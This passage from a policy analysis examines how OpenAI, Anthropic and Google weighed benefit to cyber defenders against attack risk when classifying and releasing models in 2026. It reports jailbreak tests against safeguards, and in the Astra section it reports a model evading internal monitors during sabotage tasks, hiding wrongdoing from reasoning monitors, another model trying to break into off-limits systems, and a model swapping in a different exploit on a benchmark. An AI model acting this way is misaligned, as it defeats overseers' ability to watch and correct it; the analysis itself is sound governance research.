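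For cyber capability, though, the requirement is weak. The reports need only cover the threats behind the four thresholds, and Anthropic does not publish one with each model. Between reports, it must publish an analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed for chemical and biological, misalignment or automated-research risks. But the policy does not require that analysis to cover cyber risk or weigh benefits. Anthropic could therefore release a model far better at cyberattacks without having to explain how it had weighed the benefits against that danger.

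OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, with oversight from a board committee. The framework's main sections do not include a step where leaders weigh benefits against remaining risk.

It is not entirely clear whether OpenAI changed the framework after August 2026. Under the April 2025 version, the company had to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. Its September post on Astra gives the Critical threshold in almost the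 same words as the 2025 version and mentions no revision. The definition therefore seems to have stayed the same, and it did not include defender benefit. The post describes the new safeguards but not how strong they had to be.

### When a rival releases a comparable model

All three frameworks let a developer take other companies' models into account, on very different conditions.

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

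Google may treat its release as adding little risk if a similarly capable public model has few protections. It may also judge its security against theft adequate if that security matches what others apply to similar models. Neither clause requires Google to make a public announcement or to keep its protections stronger than those of the less protective company.

Anthropic can rely on the same reasoning if it also publishes a comparison with its competitors and describes the benefits and its efforts to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, must approve the report. Anthropic has also promised to delay models that cross its automated-research threshold while it has a significant lead and cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained. This promise has never covered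 cyber capability, and it lapses once Anthropic loses the lead.

The first version of Anthropic's policy was much stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic says it changed the policy because if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections determine the pace of development.

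That argument is serious but has a well-known flaw. Suppose two companies each sell a model that would let the same criminals break into hospitals. Each can truthfully claim that withdrawing its own model would prevent no attacks, because the criminals would switch to the other one, but the attacks would stop if both withdrew. OpenAI's conditions limit this problem better than Google's, since a company that has to stay stricter than its weakest rival cannot become the weakest itself, though it could still lower its standards most of the way to that rival's level.

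### The case for netting

Refusals can also weaken security. If a filter stops a hospital's staff from confirming a flaw in their own system, the flaw may stay open until an attacker finds it. A framework that covers only attacker uplift omits this harm.

OpenAI made the argument in its April 2026 action plan, where it opposed limiting such models to a very small number of approved partners because attackers "will not wait" and even mid-tier AI systems can give them a meaningful advantage. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It also said in that announcement that, to its knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards robust enough for general release of a model like Mythos Preview. If both statements are right, withholding such a model leaves most defenders without help they will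 need, while releasing it gives attackers help that nobody can reliably block. A developer would struggle to choose between these options without some estimate of both harms.

The prospect of rival models strengthens the case, because withholding a model protects people only until attackers can get a comparable one. Brockman's few months, Ee and Kraprayoon's eight months and Anthropic's 6 to 12 months are all estimates, not measurements of how long open models take to match a leading model on the same cyber tests. The attackers whose exposed server Google found were running their own models, so models outside any developer's control were already good enough for some automated attacks, though not necessarily close to the best models.

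Withholding a model has value even if rival models arrive soon afterwards, though their arrival limits the benefit. If a model would add $1 billion a month to losses from attacks, holding it back for eight months would prevent $8 billion in losses, and more if defenders used the time to patch.

If attackers will soon have an equally good model from another developer, so will defenders, which limits the model's benefit as well as its uplift. A developer that subtracts what rivals would have given attackers anyway must also subtract what they would have given defenders. It is inconsistent to count every flaw a model helped to fix but only the small extra help it gave attackers. With the same baseline for both sides, most of what remains is the head start, plus any lasting difference in who has access and how well the safeguards work.

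### The case against netting

Netting adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. The gains go first to organisations with early access and staff who can act on the results, while the losses fall disproportionately on those who cannot patch, such as owners of old medical equipment or of websites running an unsupported version of PHP. A net gain of $1 billion could consist of $3 billion saved by large software companies and their customers and $2 billion lost by small hospitals and councils.

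This objection is not decisive, because most public policies leave some people worse off. But when a government adopts such a policy, those people can usually vote against it or demand compensation. A hospital that has never bought anything from an AI company has no comparable way to influence the company's decision, so the company should at least report the effects on the two groups separately.

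Attackers can benefit from a release immediately, while defenders benefit only as users install patches. The same release could be harmful over one year and beneficial over five, so a claim about its net effect means very little without a stated period.

The most serious problem is that a rare catastrophe can outweigh everything that happens in an ordinary year. Developers wrote these frameworks to prevent catastrophes, and OpenAI sets the threshold for severe harm at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Patches produce small, countable benefits every month, while the harm from a catastrophe appears in the figures only after it happens, so a running total of observed gains and losses could look favourable until then.

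### An illustration with invented figures

Suppose that releasing a model would avert $10 billion of ordinary losses over a year. That is about 2% of the $500 billion that Anthropic gives as a rough annual cost of cybercrime. Suppose also that the release adds a small probability, *p*, of an event that costs $1 trillion, such as a long failure of payment systems and power grids in several countries. In billions of dollars, the expected net benefit is:

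**net benefit = 10 − 1,000 × *p***

| Added probability of the event | Expected loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $20 billion | $10 billion loss |
| 1% | $10 billion | Break-even |
| 0.5% | $5 billion | $5 billion gain |

Whether the release is a good idea depends on whether the probability is 0.5% or 2%, and no one could learn which from experience in time. Even if the risk stayed constant, ruling out an annual probability of 1% with 95% confidence would take about 300 years without such an event. Counting patches more precisely would not help either, because it would improve only the $10 billion estimate.

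The calculation also favors release because it treats one loss of $1 trillion as no worse than a hundred separate losses of $10 billion. A society can recover from the smaller losses one at a time, but it might struggle to restore its hospitals, banks and electricity all at once. Anyone who gives extra weight to that danger would want a probability well below 1%.

The developer also has options between full release and no release. Suppose the probability is 2% with wide release, and that limiting the model to vetted defenders keeps half the benefit and cuts the probability to 0.2%. This turns an expected loss of $10 billion into an expected gain of $3 billion (5 − 2), so weighing benefits against risks supports restricted access but not general release.

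### Does more investment eventually favour defenders?

The illustration treats the benefit and the risk as fixed, but both would change as attackers and defenders made more use of AI. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied a general version of this problem in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019). They used simple mathematical models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws to examine how an attacker's chance of success changes when both sides invest more. In both cases, growing investment by both sides favoured attackers while investment was low and defenders once it was high enough, a pattern they called offensive-then-defensive scaling.

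In a simplified model for software, attackers and defenders search a program equally hard, each side independently finds any given flaw with probability *p*, and defenders patch whatever they find. An attacker can use a flaw only if defenders missed it, so the probability that a given flaw is both found by the attacker and still usable is *p* × (1 − *p*). At first, more searching mostly gives attackers flaws that defenders have missed, but once defenders have found nearly everything, almost every flaw an attacker finds has already been patched.

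That assumes every user installs every patch. If only a share *u* of systems is up to date, the average number of usable flaws on a machine is 100 × *p* × (1 − *u* × *p*).

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if everyone patches | If 90% of systems are patched | If half are patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 28 | 38 |
| 90% | 9 | 17 | 50 |
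| 99% | 1 | 11 | 50 |

When everyone patches, the danger peaks once each side has found half of the flaws and then falls, but each side has to find 99% of them before the danger returns to its starting level. When only half of systems are patched, the danger never falls. The peak comes at *p* = 1 ÷ (2*u*), which is beyond 100% for any *u* below a half. Four weeks after the PHP emergency, more than half of the exposed servers still lacked the patches. Users do install patches eventually, so the last column overstates the danger from any single flaw over several years. But it suggests that installing patches faster may do more than searching better for flaws to bring about the phase that favours defenders.

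Garfinkel and Dafoe thought their results could help explain AI's effects where it essentially scales up existing capabilities. Much of the recent evidence fits this description because AI agents search code much as people did, but faster and more cheaply. In curl, the easy-to-find flaws already seem to be running out.

Other features of AI fit the theory less well. The simplified version has a fixed number of flaws, even though programmers keep adding code, and it leaves out what attackers learn from patches. Many attacks don't need a software flaw. Meta's third cyber threshold, for example, concerns large-scale fraud and scams, which deceive people and can't be stopped by patching software. Finally, OpenAI uses Critical for capabilities that could create "a qualitatively new threat vector". A model that plans and carries out novel attacks by itself may do more than scale up existing attacks,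 and the theory is least informative about that case.

Even if the theory is right about the long run, it does not specify when more investment will stop favoring attackers and start favoring defenders. Developers could be right that defenders will eventually gain the advantage, yet release models while more investment still helps attackers.

### What a net threshold would require

Before a developer could reasonably set a threshold by net effect, it would need several measurements that the frameworks do not currently demand.

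Developers should test the same model's skill at both attack and defence. The attack tests should use networks with active defenders. The defence tests should include writing patches that withstand an independent attempt to bypass them, and detecting intruders among normal users.

The developer could use the same dated baseline to measure how much a new model helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. For example, it could compare attackers and defenders who use the new model with those who use the best open-weight model of the same month. It would have to repeat the comparison as open models improved.

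Figures from partners and customers cover the organisations most likely to benefit. The developer would also need to know whether organisations that never used the model had more or fewer break-ins during a period it had chosen in advance.

Nobody can directly observe the chance of a catastrophe, but a developer can set an upper limit on it by estimating the steps that lead to one. Suppose 20 capable groups try to misuse the model in a year, each has a 5% chance of getting past the safeguards, 10% of those then take over a critical system, and one takeover in ten spreads into a catastrophe. The annual probability is roughly 20 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, which is the break-even point in the illustration. If any one of these estimates is half the true value, the expected result becomes a loss of $10 billion. Repeated tests of the safeguards and realistic attack exercises could narrow the second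 and third estimates considerably. Estimating the number of groups requires intelligence about attackers, much of which governments hold, and the chance that a takeover spreads would remain largely a matter of judgement.

Given that uncertainty, a developer has good reason to leave defender benefit out of the threshold and consider it when deciding who gets access and on what terms. A threshold based only on attack ability will sometimes lead to extra scrutiny of a model that turns out to improve security overall. That mistake takes up time and delays some patches, but the developer can correct it. If the developer instead subtracts defender benefit from attack ability and wrongly clears a dangerous model, it may not discover the mistake until the damage is done.

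## Whether defender claims changed classifications and releases

During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic considered the benefit to defenders mainly when deciding who could use their strongest cyber models, and for what. There is little sign that either company lowered a model's classification because of that benefit. The companies changed their release terms several times and mostly attributed the changes to better safeguards.

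| Launch in 2026 | Model | Cyber classification | Who could use it at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, as a precaution | The public, with filters; identity checks for frequent high-risk security work |
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | None; Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold | About 50 selected organisations |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | None | The public, with an older model answering security requests |
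| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 | None | Vetted partners in Project Glasswing |
| 2 September | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | None reported in The Hacker News | Defenders chosen by Google |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Critical | The public, with filters; a few testers for advanced security work |
| November | GPT-6 Cyber | Critical | Specially approved members of Daybreak Red |

### The first High rating

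OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating a whole attack, and working consistently. It chose one test for each skill. GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency, but GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three tests. It completed 80% of the simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex.

Under OpenAI's rules, passing all three was necessary for a High rating but not sufficient. OpenAI also had some evidence for a lower rating, since Irregular found that the model could not solve any of the multi-stage attacks in CyScenarioBench. It still chose High because it could not rule that level out. If the promised help for defenders had been influencing the classification, it would have been easy to choose the lower level in this doubtful case.

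The release terms partly reflected the defensive argument. Logged-in users got the model's cyber capabilities by default, subject to monitoring, and those who often made risky requests had to verify their identity through the trusted-access programme. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards at launch were mainly meant to impede attackers. It expected support for defenders to become central "in the medium term" and called that work "nascent today".

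OpenAI justified the release itself by judging that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The evidence for that judgement was mixed. Testers spent 1,375 hours trying to get past one of the filters with universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests. They found six complete ones and 14 partial ones. The UK AI Security Institute developed its own universal jailbreak in about ten hours. With up to 200 tries per request, it obtained forbidden output for about 78% of the requests in a test set.

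OpenAI decided these results did not justify a delay. It argued that jailbreaks would be hard to discover, that its monitors could still catch people who used them, and that it could fix the gaps it learned about. OpenAI therefore did not require safeguards to be close to unbreakable before releasing a High model.

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it decided against a general release "largely" because of the model's cybersecurity skills. In tests, the model had found and exploited zero-days in major operating systems and browsers on its own. Anthropic said the same skills could help defenders but could also speed up attacks if everyone had them. It therefore gave the model to selected partners, under terms that restricted its use to security work.

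Anthropic withheld the model from general release because of the danger from attackers. It could also have limited the model to its own staff, but it gave about 50 organisations access because of the benefit to defenders. This is the clearest case of a defender claim affecting a release in 2026.

Anthropic wrote in a system card footnote that its decision to restrict the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, the company assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. The assessment therefore did not cover the danger that led the company to withhold the model.

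Readers disagreed about what the footnote implied. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think*, a commenter objected to the pessimistic reading that the policy "has failed to gate this release". The commenter suggested instead that Anthropic thought the model posed a specific threat that called for a limited release, rather than a general danger from a too-powerful intelligence. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi also saw the threat as concrete, unlike the vague worries that led OpenAI to delay GPT-2 years earlier. He argued that a public release would have given attackers a "cornucopia of zero-day exploits".

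The specific reading fits what Anthropic wrote about the model's cyber skills, but the complaint about the policy still stands, because a policy without a cyber threshold could not have required Anthropic to withhold a model for those skills. Anthropic was more cautious than its policy required, which was good for this release, but outsiders have no assurance that it will be as cautious with the next one.

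### How a stronger model became public nine weeks later

In the April launch post for Glasswing, Anthropic said that before it could release models of this class widely, it needed safeguards that could "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs". It planned to refine these safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners. The two models have the same weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model can do) but different safeguards. In exploit development and similar tests, Anthropic found Mythos 5 far ahead of the older Opus 4.8 and "only modestly above Claude Mythos Preview". Without its safeguards, Fable 5 was therefore at least as dangerous as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld.

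Fable 5 has classifiers, automated filters that detect requests about cybersecurity and pass them to Opus 4.8, so it performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. Anthropic says these and other new safeguards allowed it to release the model safely, and calls breaking the cyber safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The title of Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is accurate for ordinary users, but someone who defeated the classifiers would have access to the full model.

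Better safeguards are the most convincing explanation for the change, partly because Anthropic had named them as the condition two months earlier. That makes it less likely that the company invented the reason afterwards.

Defenders' progress is a poor explanation for the release. Less than three weeks earlier, open-source maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Large partners may have fixed flaws faster, but a company waiting for defenders to finish would have had good reason to wait longer.

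Competition may have affected the timing, because Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. However, Anthropic did not need that argument to justify releasing Fable 5, which was supposed to give the public no more cyber capability than Opus 4.8 did.

When Anthropic expanded Glasswing, it said that no developer it knew of had safeguards robust enough for the general release of a model like Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* places that expansion earlier in June, only days before Fable 5's release, which makes the statement harder to reconcile with the release. The two are consistent if Anthropic meant safeguards that let the public use the model's cyber skills while stopping attackers. Fable 5's filters were much cruder and sent the whole subject to another model.

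Anthropic loosened those terms over the following months. Claude Opus 5 lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities, and by September The Hacker News reported that Fable 5.1 could look for them too. The public could therefore use a model that, in Anthropic's tests, had nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities, though it was much weaker at exploiting them.

In this case, a claim about defenders directly affected a public release. Anthropic allowed searches of source code but not of compiled programs, on the grounds that defenders are more likely to have the source code.

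The US government also changed release terms that summer. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* says access to both models was suspended on 12 June, three days after their launch, following a US export-control directive. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says the company had planned broad access to its next models but began with a small group of partners at the US government's request. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, treats all three models in the family as High. A model's release terms are therefore weak evidence of where its developer has set a threshold, since a government may have imposed or requested them.

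### What justified the release of Astra

OpenAI made two formal judgements about Astra, one on the model's capability and one on its safeguards. It also argued that defenders should have wider access. The three are easy to confuse because they appear in the same documents.

A model reaches Critical if it can either exploit zero-days in "many hardened real-world critical systems" on its own, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, some standard tools and up to 64 helper agents, but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the released product's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. It also took full control of a hardened operating system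 within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary account.

Other evidence in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) was less clear. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI also thinks Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench may be inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published one and used that instead.

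OpenAI could have kept the model at High by arguing that a browser and an operating system were not "many" systems. It chose Critical instead, under a definition that does not refer to defenders. It also took the stricter option with GPT-5.3-Codex, when it could have defended the less strict one.

When OpenAI announced the Critical rating on 1 September, it also said it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal report, summarized publicly in the system card, informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision to launch.

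The published evidence is stronger than it was in February. Previously reported jailbreaks did not lead to working exploits on ExploitBench. OpenAI found new ones that did help with exploit development and says it acted on them. Four outside companies, which could see which safeguard had blocked each attempt, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. In a test of the risk of a model acting on its own, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into off-limits systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

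Some of the results also weaken OpenAI's case. OpenAI's monitors read Astra's written reasoning for warning signs, but Astra controls that reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to reveal wrongdoing in it. Astra also sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks when testers told it to avoid detection. OpenAI says its monitor for outside users can miss harmful actions or intervene too late.

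**Defenders.** The argument about defenders has its own short part of the system card. OpenAI writes that defenders must find and fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, and describes plans to widen their access in stages, beginning with a limited set of organisations and full safeguards. It also tested how much more Astra would do under the looser Daybreak Blue settings:

| Type of request | Completed with standard safeguards | Completed with Daybreak Blue |
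|---|---|---|
| Creating an exploit to prove a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
| Testing a system by attacking it | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Under Blue, Astra also completed every task involving finding, analysing or patching vulnerabilities, but only 3.5% of the most advanced requests. These figures measure what the safeguards let through. They would support a claim that Blue is useful to security teams, but OpenAI had not yet given most of those teams access to that version of Astra.

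OpenAI's framework required the safeguards judgement for Astra's launch but did not require any claim about benefit to defenders. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, lists the seven most important things to know about the launch's safety, and benefit to defenders is not among them.

The order of access also supports this conclusion. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders and withheld it from the public. OpenAI released Astra to the public with its cyber skills heavily restricted, and most defenders had to wait for fuller access. A company releasing a model mainly to help defenders would be unlikely to start with a version that completed 2.4% of requests to prove a flaw. OpenAI may have given defenders more weight in internal discussions, but its published reasoning does not depend on benefits to them.

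### Models released for security work

Defender benefit mattered more in the release of models built for security work. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which it was delaying because of the model's attack skills. Three days later, as Axios noted, it offered GPT-5.6-Cyber to vetted defenders. OpenAI had trained this model to refuse less and to be better at finding zero-days and combining exploits. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* reports that it reached High but not Critical.

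GPT-6 Cyber followed in November and was better than Astra at most cyber tasks. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI gave it the same Critical rating as Astra, so its intended use in defence did not lower its rating. But its users are allowed to develop exploits that ordinary Astra users cannot. OpenAI must therefore rely on vetting and monitoring to prevent much of the misuse that refusals prevent in Astra, and the case for release depends heavily on the claim that the people given access are defenders.

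Google's closest equivalent is Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, which it offered through the new Fairwind Program. Google says this gives governments, healthcare providers, telecommunications companies and other important defenders "an early advantage". The Hacker News reports that Google is working with more than 650 partners. Google also released a general version of Gemini 3.8 Flash with tighter cyber safeguards.

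All three companies ended the year with one version for the public and another for vetted defenders. Since the public versions already had safeguards, the main justification for a second version is its benefit to defenders.

### Did the thresholds change?

OpenAI kept essentially the same definitions of High and Critical but changed the tests for them. By September it had replaced two of the three tests it used for High in February with harder ones, because the best models had become too good at the old ones for the results to be informative. For several of the biology tests, Astra's system card gives a score that would indicate dangerous capability, but it gives none for the cyber tests. The Critical rating was therefore an expert judgement, and outsiders cannot calculate whether a slightly weaker model would also have received it.

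OpenAI narrowed one consequence of a High cyber rating. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, it said the framework's wording on internal use was ambiguous and could be read as requiring safeguards inside the company for every model rated High in cyber. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It also acknowledged there that it had no robust test for that kind of autonomy, which now helped determine whether the safeguards were required.

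OpenAI presented this as a clarification and did not mention defenders as a reason. The Hugging Face break-in that summer showed that models could do harm before anyone outside the company used them. OpenAI applied the requirement to Astra, citing its cyber skills and its ability to act autonomously.

Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold for defender claims to change. Earlier versions of its policy named cyber operations only as a capability that needed continued assessment, which is probably what the Frontier Model Forum listed as a threshold in January. The February rewrite did not add a formal threshold. Anthropic could therefore decide about Mythos Preview case by case, and defender benefit could influence the decision.

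### Did the bar move, or did safeguards improve?

On one reading, developers gradually accepted more dangerous releases. Anthropic withheld a model in April, released an equally capable one with filters in June, and later gave the public a comparable ability to search source code. OpenAI released a Critical model 27 days after first saying it might have one and two days after confirming the rating, so outsiders had little time to examine the decision. OpenAI also did not say how strong the safeguards for a Critical model had to be, so it could call almost any improvement sufficient.

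On the other reading, the standard for release stayed the same, and better safeguards allowed stronger models to meet it. OpenAI twice chose the higher classification when it was unsure which applied. It delayed parts of Astra's development, paused work that did not comply with its new controls, and gave ordinary users access to very little of the model's ability to carry out attacks. Fable 5's filters were likewise meant to keep the public's access to cyber capability at its existing level. OpenAI also continued to distinguish between classification levels. On 22 September, it rated two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, as High and gave them the safeguards it had used for GPT-5.6, not the full set it had built for Astra.

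A crude calculation shows how the second reading could be right. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's challenges, about 2.5 times as many as GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 34. From Sol to Astra, the share of cyber jailbreak prompts that the model failed to refuse fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. If the danger to the public were capability multiplied by the share of jailbreaks that work, it would have fallen by about half.

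The real change could be quite different. OpenAI's test prompts came from attacker models instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models, which probably makes Astra look more resistant to jailbreaks than it is, though half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training. The calculation also leaves out the filters around both models. Most importantly, an attack on a hardened system could do far more damage than several attacks on weak ones, so counting solved challenges may greatly understate how much more dangerous Astra is.

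The second reading fits OpenAI's classifications well and also fits the original release of Fable 5. The first reading fits Anthropic's later decision to let the public search for flaws, because that decision deliberately made more of the capability available. It is still unclear whether OpenAI accepted more remaining risk with Astra than with GPT-5.3-Codex. To find out, OpenAI would have to test both models' complete safeguards against the same attackers and estimate how much harm a successful jailbreak of each model could do.

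## Commercial interest and the credibility of the claims

The companies that sell these models also supply most of the evidence that the safeguards work and that defenders benefit. OpenAI and Anthropic are also preparing to list their shares. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* points out that this gives both companies an interest in showing that powerful models come with visible protections. The claim that defenders benefit can therefore serve as both a safety argument and advertising.

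### What developers sell to defenders

Developers charge for most of these tools by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* gives the price of Claude Mythos Preview as $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. A run that read two million tokens and wrote 400,000 would cost $100.

Other products reach more customers. Anthropic opened Claude Security to all its Enterprise customers in April (Anthropic, *Claude Security is now in public beta*, 2026). In August it moved the scans to Claude Mythos 5, charging the standard token rates. OpenAI made Codex Security free to paying ChatGPT customers for its first month (OpenAI, *Codex Security now in research preview*) and has since introduced token-based billing (OpenAI, *Codex Security*). Daybreak combines OpenAI's cyber models and Codex Security with more than 35 products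 and services that other companies run. Google offers CodeMender through its cloud, where customers can choose among Gemini models to balance cost, speed and depth.

When customers pay by the token, an AI developer earns as much from a scan that produces only false alarms as from one that uses the same number of tokens and finds a serious flaw. Customers can stop paying if the results are poor, but they have to check the results to know that.

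### Cash and credit

Most of what developers give defenders is free or cheaper use of their own products.

| Offer | Stated value | Cash | Credit and other help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Python Software Foundation, January 2026 | $1.5 million over two years | Apparently all | None mentioned |
| Anthropic, Project Glasswing, April 2026 | Up to $104 million | $4 million | Up to $100 million in credits |
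| Anthropic, Defender Advantage Fund, August 2026 | $35 million | None | All credits |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity grants, 2026 | $10 million | None stated | API credits |
| OpenAI, open-source support, undated | $17 million | Not separated | API credits and "direct support" |
| OpenAI, Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, September 2026 | $1 billion over six months | None stated | Subsidised access, training and technical support |

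*Anthropic invests $1.5 million in the Python Software Foundation* (Willison, 2026) is the source for the first entry, and *A cyber defense program built around controlled access* (Developments Today) is the source for the form of OpenAI's grants. OpenAI's $17 million may include some of the $10 million. Anthropic's cash gifts in the table total $5.5 million, about $1 for every $25 of credit. The Apache Software Foundation has announced a $1.5 million donation from Anthropic, probably part of the Glasswing money, to help fund its build systems and security processes.

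Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) describes the $1 billion as "credit against OpenAI's own products". The Next Web notes that OpenAI has not published a list price for the subsidised access, so nobody outside the company can calculate the discount.

A dollar of credit also costs the developer less than a dollar. If $100 worth of Mythos Preview usage cost Anthropic $40 to run, the $100 million in Glasswing credits would cost it $40 million if partners used them all. The credits may win future customers, since an organisation that has built its security work around one company's model will find it harder to switch when the credits run out.

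Credits are still valuable to an organisation that has skilled staff but too little money for scanning, though they are much less useful to one that has nobody to read the results. OpenAI's October search of Linux cost $1.2 million, so a billion dollars would pay for more than 800 such searches, each producing hundreds of findings for people to review. The Next Web observes that a rural water authority with a better scanner "still has the same two engineers". OpenAI's offer of training and hands-on help partly addresses this problem. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, the $35 million in Anthropic's fund would pay 175 of them for a year if given as cash, but credits can't be spent on salaries.

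### How a claim gains support

A developer typically gives selected organisations early access, then publishes quotations from some of them in its announcement. In April, Anthropic said that hundreds of organisations had tested Claude Security, and it published comments from five people. One said that patches built with the tool had closed real vulnerabilities "in minutes, not days". None of the five said how many flaws the tool had found, gave a false-alarm rate or compared it with another tool. The comments are good evidence that some security teams like the product, but a developer with hundreds of testers to choose from could probably find five who would praise a mediocre product.

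OpenAI's May announcement of GPT-5.5-Cyber included supporting statements from Cisco, Intel, SentinelOne and Snyk. Intel said it "looks forward to partnering with OpenAI", which expresses a hope rather than reporting a result. Cisco was also a launch partner in Anthropic's Glasswing, and SentinelOne was building Claude Opus 4.7 into its products. Their praise for OpenAI's model is therefore weak evidence that it is better than Anthropic's.

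Many partners also sell something that depends on the models. Glasswing had eleven launch partners besides Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered Mythos Preview through their clouds, while CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were putting Opus 4.7 into their security software. Thales, whose executive praised CodeMender's speed, supplies threat intelligence for another Google security product covered in the same Help Net Security article. The executive may be right, but Thales benefits if Google's security business grows.

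AI developers hold most of the evidence that could confirm or contradict claims that their models benefit defenders, including flaws they have not yet disclosed, and they can learn more by monitoring users. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* reports that OpenAI may require users with the most access to let it keep their data, which would allow it to see which flaws they investigate. The article warns that a breach of those records could give attackers a guide to unpatched systems.

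Developers also decide who joins their programmes. In IT Brew's *Anthropic's Glasswing spreads its wings*, Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology approved of Glasswing's expansion but asked whether OpenAI and Anthropic should be in charge of such partnerships, which have traditionally been between governments and industry. She also called the benefit to organisations with fewer resources a "huge, open question".

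### How independent the sources are

Critics also have commercial interests. AISLE, a security firm, sells an AI system that competes with Anthropic's at finding flaws, and it has published some of the best-known doubts about Mythos Preview. VulnCheck and 1Password also sell security products. The table gives rough grades for the main sources used to assess defender benefit, since a source can be reliable on one question but not another.

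| Source | Independence | Most useful for | Interest or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Low | What a model did in their own tests | They sell the model and decide on its release |
| Partners: Cisco, SentinelOne, Thales | Low | Whether a tool suits their own work | Early access, or business with the developer |
| Other security vendors: AISLE, VulnCheck, 1Password | Medium | Errors in developers' claims | They gain customers or attention from doubt |
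| Maintainers: curl, wolfSSL, Mozilla | High for their own software | Whether a flaw is real and serious | Some receive free scans or other help |
| Government agencies: UK AI Security Institute, ENISA, CISA | Fairly high | Attack tests; confirmed attacks | Testers may depend on developers for access |
| Academic and other researchers: Mosk, the BountyBench team | High | Comparisons between firms or models | They see mostly public data |

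A result can be more trustworthy than its source's grade suggests if others can check it, as wolfSSL's maintainers did with Anthropic's finding. Test scores are harder to confirm. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber had scored a record 85.6% on CyberGym, but Mascellino noted in *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws* (2026) that the figure came from the company's own testing.

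### Reproducing the findings with smaller models

Anthropic's claim to be giving defenders a head start depends partly on Mythos Preview finding flaws that publicly available models would miss. AISLE's founder, Fort, tested this in April in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort isolated the code containing two flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to eight small or inexpensive models, most of them open-weight. Each model got a single prompt and no tools.

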